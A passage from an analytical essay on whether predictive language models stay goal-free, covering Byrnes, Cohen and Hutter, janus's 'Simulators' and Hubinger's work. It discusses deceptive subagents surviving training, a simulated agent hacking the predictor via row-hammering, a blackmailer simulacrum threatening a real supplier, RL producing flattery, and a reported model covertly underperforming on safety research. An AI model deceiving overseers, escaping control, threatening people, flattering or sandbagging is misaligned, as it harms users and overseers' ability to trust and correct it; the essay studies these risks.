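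A commenter shared the intuition but pointed out that a strong text predictor would have to understand such effects to predict reports of security flaws or essays on AI alignment. Byrnes agreed that it could know all this, and could even watch itself in a mirror and understand everything it might do. He suggested that it could still study the universe as if from outside, without treating its own steps as events in that universe. The commenter found this confusing.

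Byrnes's case for internal search makes the leap to goals about the outside world look smaller than he suggests. A predictor that searches among strategies already chooses steps for their consequences, as people do. It only has to start considering consequences outside the computation too, and Byrnes needs to explain why it would not.

### Cohen and Hutter on imitating people

The AI researchers Cohen and Hutter (2025) offer such a reason in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which discusses systems trained to predict what a person would do. They begin by noting that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human.

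They then consider a "subagent" inside the imitator that directs its computation towards accurate predictions. The subagent needs beliefs about what its choices do, and they compare two models it might use. In Model N, the effects of a choice end when the computation ends. In Model M, the choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, with further effects on the world. Both models can contain the same detailed knowledge of Earth.

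To compare options, the subagent must work out what would happen if it made choices that it will not in fact make. A description of Earth includes the choices the computer really makes but not how to insert the others, so Model M must specify that too. The subagent has also never seen one of its choices affect the outside world before the computation ended. Model N therefore explains all of the subagent's experience and is simpler. Accidental leaks from the hardware are rare, and a subagent that believes Model N has no reason to look for one. This gives an argument for Byrnes's hunch based on simplicity, which Hubinger had used against him.

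Cohen and Hutter make two objections to deceptive alignment in imitators. A deceptive subagent has to believe that it lives in a program on Earth, that its outputs in training change its weights, and that its later outputs will affect the world. They argue that these beliefs do not follow from what it observes. It can do its job while treating each computation as a world that ends before the next weight update, and without identifying itself with anything on Earth.

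Their other objection is that training would gradually remove the subagent. To imitate well, a deceptive imitator must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer, which Cohen and Hutter remark a rock could do. Gradient descent should therefore replace the subagent with a fixed "yes" or put its weights to better use. The subagent cannot prevent this, since choosing whether to approve gives it far too little control over how thousands of separate weights change.

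The two parts might share weights, which would make the subagent harder to remove. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and loses its skill with music as the shared weights adapt. They concede that this objection is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

The opening point does not generalize to all prediction. A system that predicts cell images or stock prices is not imitating a person, and its data contain no human standard of behavior. The other arguments generalize better because they depend on how the system learns, not on whom it imitates. Any predictor trained on settled data could use Model N, and training should weaken any part that only approves another part's answers.

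They are weaker for language models. Training text can include accounts of how developers train and release such models, which would give a subagent much of the information it needs for Model M. The subagent would still have to connect its own choices to those accounts, but Model N's advantage would be smaller. It is also uncertain how closely gradient descent follows this notion of simplicity.

Cohen and Hutter's reassurance does not cover RL agents that plan over long periods, which they consider a real extinction risk. Developers often try to keep a language model safe during RL by penalizing it for straying from the original predictive model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent, so even a harmless predictor may be a poor safeguard once RL begins.

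## What the argument says about language models as simulators

A predictor with no goals still has to predict people who have them. Byrnes's second hard problem is that predicting a schemer accurately enough may require carrying out the schemer's reasoning.

### An agent inside the prediction

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes uses himself as an example. Suppose he suspects that our universe is a simulation, watches for evidence, and tries to hack into the computer that runs it. A predictor whose world-model includes Byrnes might simulate him to predict what he would do next. The simulated Byrnes would be right that he is in a simulation. If he thought of a row-hammering attack that would give him control of the predictor, the predictor might carry out the attack while computing his next steps. Byrnes considered this logic pretty sound.

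He was still mildly optimistic, because the predictor in his design is only one part of an AGI. The AGI has to cope with hostile people and other AIs anyway, and developers could try to shelter it early in training, until it was capable and aligned enough to protect itself. The world-model would also do a fairly limited amount of computation before the value function and planner queried it again. The value function and planner could learn not to emulate a possibly hostile algorithm step by step, or to do so only in a very secure sandbox.

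One commenter worried that simulated agents might appear early in training and take over before the AGI had learned to avoid them. Byrnes agreed and said developers would have to instill safe motivations before the system became dangerous, though he wished he had a better idea.

A base model, trained only to predict text, has no value function to mark a line of thought as dangerous and no planner to steer away from it. Whoever writes the prompt largely decides which character the model imitates. The model does only a fixed amount of computation for each word, which leaves little room for an elaborate hardware attack in a single step. But when the model continues its own text, that text carries the character's reasoning from one step to the next. The character can also affect the world without corrupting any computer memory, because people read what it writes.

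### Simulators and simulacra

The essay "Simulators", published by the pseudonymous researcher janus in September 2022, is about this relationship between a model and its characters. Earlier writers had mostly sorted advanced AI into a few types. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* illustrates three of them with global warming. An agent has the built-in goal of stopping global warming, a genie writes an angry letter to the coal industry when told to, and an oracle explains how best to stop the warming. GPT-3 didn't fit any of these types, though it could imitate all of them.

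In janus's terms, the trained model is a simulator, and the characters and processes in its text are simulacra. The model relates to a simulacrum as the laws of physics relate to something that obeys them. A student's failure on an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics rule out passing, since another student obeying the same laws may pass. Likewise, one bad answer from GPT-3 may be better evidence about the character the prompt called up than about what the model can do.

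According to the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor doesn't have to portray better planners, since it can also predict a foolish person or the weather. The same model can write both sides of a quarrel, and it will end the scene without regard for what either character wants.

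janus also argued against treating GPT as an agent that wants to predict text. Such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Training gives GPT no reason to do any of this. It never generates passages of text during training, so nothing it writes has consequences that the training program could score.

The essay's appendix describes a system without this protection. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. One such system, trained on anime pictures, always drew characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator could avoid detection by leaving them out, whereas a text predictor in training has no control over which text it must predict.

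The argument is close to Byrnes's, but the two writers were considering different systems:

| | Byrnes (2021) | janus (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| System | A world-model inside a larger AGI | A predictive model that people use to generate text |
| Why training doesn't reward changing the data | The answer is already fixed when the model guesses | The model's outputs are never sampled and judged by their consequences |
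| Optimization | The model will probably search internally for better predictions | The model can portray optimizers with any goal |
| Simulated agents | A strange threat that the rest of the AGI might handle | The usual way in which the model does anything |
| What remains unproved | That training produces only within-universe processing | That the trained model has no goal besides prediction |

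The last row matters most for the dispute with Hubinger. janus's orthogonality thesis assumes that the simulator is inner aligned, meaning that it pursues the prediction objective. janus listed whether to expect this among the open questions. If a model did come to care about the consequences of its outputs, janus saw no particular reason to expect it to care about predicting text. "Simulators" therefore doesn't answer Hubinger's objection to Byrnes.

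Readers connected janus's work with Byrnes's, though the resemblance doesn't show that janus took the argument from him. One reader told Byrnes, in the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, that postdictive learning was relevant to "simulators-like Language Models". On 3 September 2022, in the discussion of "Simulators", a reader called Capybasilisk quoted an old comment by Charlie Steiner on Byrnes's 2019 *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. Steiner had argued that a model asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease would repeat what people have said about curing it, because finding a new cure takes search.

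janus replied that a strong enough model might search internally, or learn such good abstractions that the cure was only an intuitive step away. Steiner answered that this would bring back the danger. Simulating a person writing in a diary is safe, but whatever finds a cure quickly is not reasoning like a human, and nobody has checked what else it might do.

### Whether "simulator" is the right word

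Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a review that the essay's core thesis was wrong. He took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and he doubted that GPT-4 worked that way. He drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", which points out that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it.

Predicting a page can require solving a problem that its author never had to solve. For example, a hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Someone can compute a hash and then paste it in front of the original text. To predict that page, a model has to reverse the hash, and simulating the author's mind would not help. Habryka expected models to do a lot of direct problem-solving, much as an actor thinks about the historical period and the difficulty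 of a scene as well as about the character.

He had also seen people draw false reassurance from the essay. Some concluded that base models could not be aware of their situation, or that language models could never outperform the people they imitate. Others thought that scaling up the models would only produce more faithful simulations.

Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't step a simulation forward internally. But he argued that training on prediction had made it possible to copy intelligence from data, which people using the older categories of agent, genie and oracle had not anticipated. He also found "simulacrum" a useful word for the assistant character that people talk to, as distinct from the AI itself.

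In Steiner's narrower reading, the "world" being simulated is the text, and the model supplies the rule for getting from one state of the text to the next. On this reading, the model need not contain a working copy of the Earth or of anyone's mind. The reading still distinguishes GPT from AlphaZero, which was trained to win at chess and cannot take the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in his style.

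Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the idea gave a good first approximation for base models. In his view, you can guess how a base model will continue a text by working out what real-world process most likely produced the text so far and what that process would write next. Habryka accepted that this could produce reasonable predictions, but thought it mostly restated the training task.

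In a comment on ryan_greenblatt's *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023), Hubinger basically agreed with the criticism of the terminology and added that *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses predictors instead of simulators for similar reasons.

Steiner's reading seems the most defensible, but it describes a model's output and not how the model produces it, so it can't support Byrnes's hunch that a predictor does only within-universe processing. Byrnes bases that hunch on what training rewards. His argument therefore doesn't depend on GPT being a simulator, and Habryka's criticism doesn't refute it.

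### When people use the output

The argument about training incentives no longer covers the whole system once people sample a model's predictions and act on them. Suppose a company gives a base model the record of a negotiation in which the buyer is a blackmailer, and software emails each new line to a real supplier. The model predicts a threat because a blackmailer would make one. The supplier then receives that threat, even though training rewarded the model only for predicting what blackmailers write, not for frightening anyone.

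If the model predicts the threat from its tone and context, the effect on the supplier plays no part in choosing the words. If it works through the blackmailer's reasoning, it may choose the words because they should frighten the supplier. Some steps then happen because of their anticipated effects on a real reader. That seems to fit Byrnes's definition of fourth-wall-breaking processing, even though the predictor has no goal of its own. Accurate imitation alone could therefore make Byrnes's hunch wrong.

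One weakness of a simulated planner is that the model isn't trained to make it succeed. janus remarked that ambitious villains in stories often fall through their own hubris, and a good predictor can predict that pattern too. This weakness offers less protection when developers build software that keeps one character going and gives it tools. One commenter also thought it might be easy to distill a simulated agent into the model itself, and that this could happen by accident.

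The reviewer nostalgebraist thought AI safety researchers were overlooking a simpler danger. A model that imitates people well, with more knowledge than any one person, might do bad things for recognizably human reasons.

### Choosing what to predict

Hubinger and colleagues tried to work out how to use such a predictor safely. They compared it to a system that predicts what a camera will show. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has recorded and infers what sort of world would have produced them.

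One possible use of a language model is to ask it for advanced research on AI alignment. When GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that no single solution existed. When the same title was labeled as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label changed the kind of document the model predicted, but the result didn't show that the model was producing the best solution it could.

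A stronger predictor might draw a more dangerous inference. A full solution is very unlikely to appear today, so a document containing one would suggest something strange had happened, perhaps that a malign superintelligence wrote it to trick people. An accurate predictor would then write what that superintelligence would write. Asking for a document from the future carries a similar risk, because powerful AIs may be writing much of the text by then. Hubinger and colleagues therefore considered it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI, as a prompt for an "AI:" character does.

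One proposal is to ask a language model to predict what people would write while doing difficult work in a world without AIs, so that it doesn't predict text by dangerous authors. Byrnes had suggested almost the same question in 2019, but mainly to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies.

It is hard to be sure that a model has accepted such a premise. An earlier GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles fake when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggested training on text labeled with its real date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a source more convincingly. But labels can be wrong, so the presence of one would not establish the text's real date or source.

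They were more hopeful about inner alignment. They considered the problem easier for predictors than for any other system they knew of, because the prediction objective is so simple, and they hoped that tools for inspecting a model's internals could address the remaining risk of deception. If they are right, the greater danger in a pure predictor comes from what people ask it to predict.

### When a model's words become training data

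The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that even with postdictive learning, a model's output can end up in the training data for its successors. Suppose a model finds an unusually good way to explain a mathematical formula. People learn it from conversations with the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. Training the next model on that text then reinforces any computation that produces the same explanation, because that computation predicts the text well.

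Over several generations of models, training can favor computations that have made the world's text more like what they predict, even if no model intends this. Kulveit expected this tendency to grow as developers trained models more often or gave them live access to the internet. He also thought models would become more self-aware as they encountered more of their own effects on the world.

Within each training run, the model is still doing postdiction, since the text it predicts already exists. But its output can influence later models when people publish it and developers collect it as training data. This feedback resembles Byrnes's stock ticker example, with a delay of months or years. It is also much weaker, because later models learn from a vast amount of other text and may not share the original model's internal computations.

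A reader of "Simulators" asked about deliberately and repeatedly prompting a model to speak as a misaligned agent, telling it that future models would train on its words, and then putting those words into the next training set. janus thought this would probably be a very bad idea. janus also expected later models to learn from such text what GPTs are like, which would make them more likely to recognize themselves.

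Text about AI might also shape the character that a model plays when addressed as an AI. *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, a January 2026 post that links to *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, reported that the reduction lasted even after post-training, the further training that developers apply to a base model. One would expect this from a simulator, because having more well-behaved AIs in the training data makes a well-behaved continuation more likely, even if the predictor hasn't acquired any values of its own.

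### Reinforcement learning after prediction

Developers now train their leading models with RL as well as prediction. Bereska and Gavves distinguish between agents that emerge accidentally as simulacra and agents that developers deliberately create through RL.

In one special case, RL with a penalty for straying from the base model leaves the model a predictor. Let P(x) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, r(x) the reward for that answer, and β the weight of the penalty. The best possible model under this scheme gives x a probability proportional to

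P(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

When β = 1, this has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)) as evidence about which answer to expect. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat RL with this penalty as another way to condition a predictor, much like prompting.

The penalties that developers use can be far weaker. janus cited an Anthropic paper that used a penalty weight (β) of 0.001, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence 1,000 times. Suppose a base model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the flattering answer earns 0.01 more reward. With β = 1, the best model flatters 10.1% of the time. With β = 0.001, the extra reward multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the best model flatters more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops before reaching this optimum, so the result also depends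 on the path training takes.

RL also removes the condition that Byrnes and janus both relied on, because developers now reward text that the model itself wrote. Training can reinforce a misleading answer if it gets a higher reward than an honest one.

Today's models provide only limited evidence about the original argument. Shah defended the simulator idea only for base models, and Habryka objected that base models had become basically irrelevant in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the gap grew during RL. Because prediction was only part of that model's training, its behavior doesn't refute a claim about prediction alone, nor does good behavior from a model trained with RL confirm the claim.
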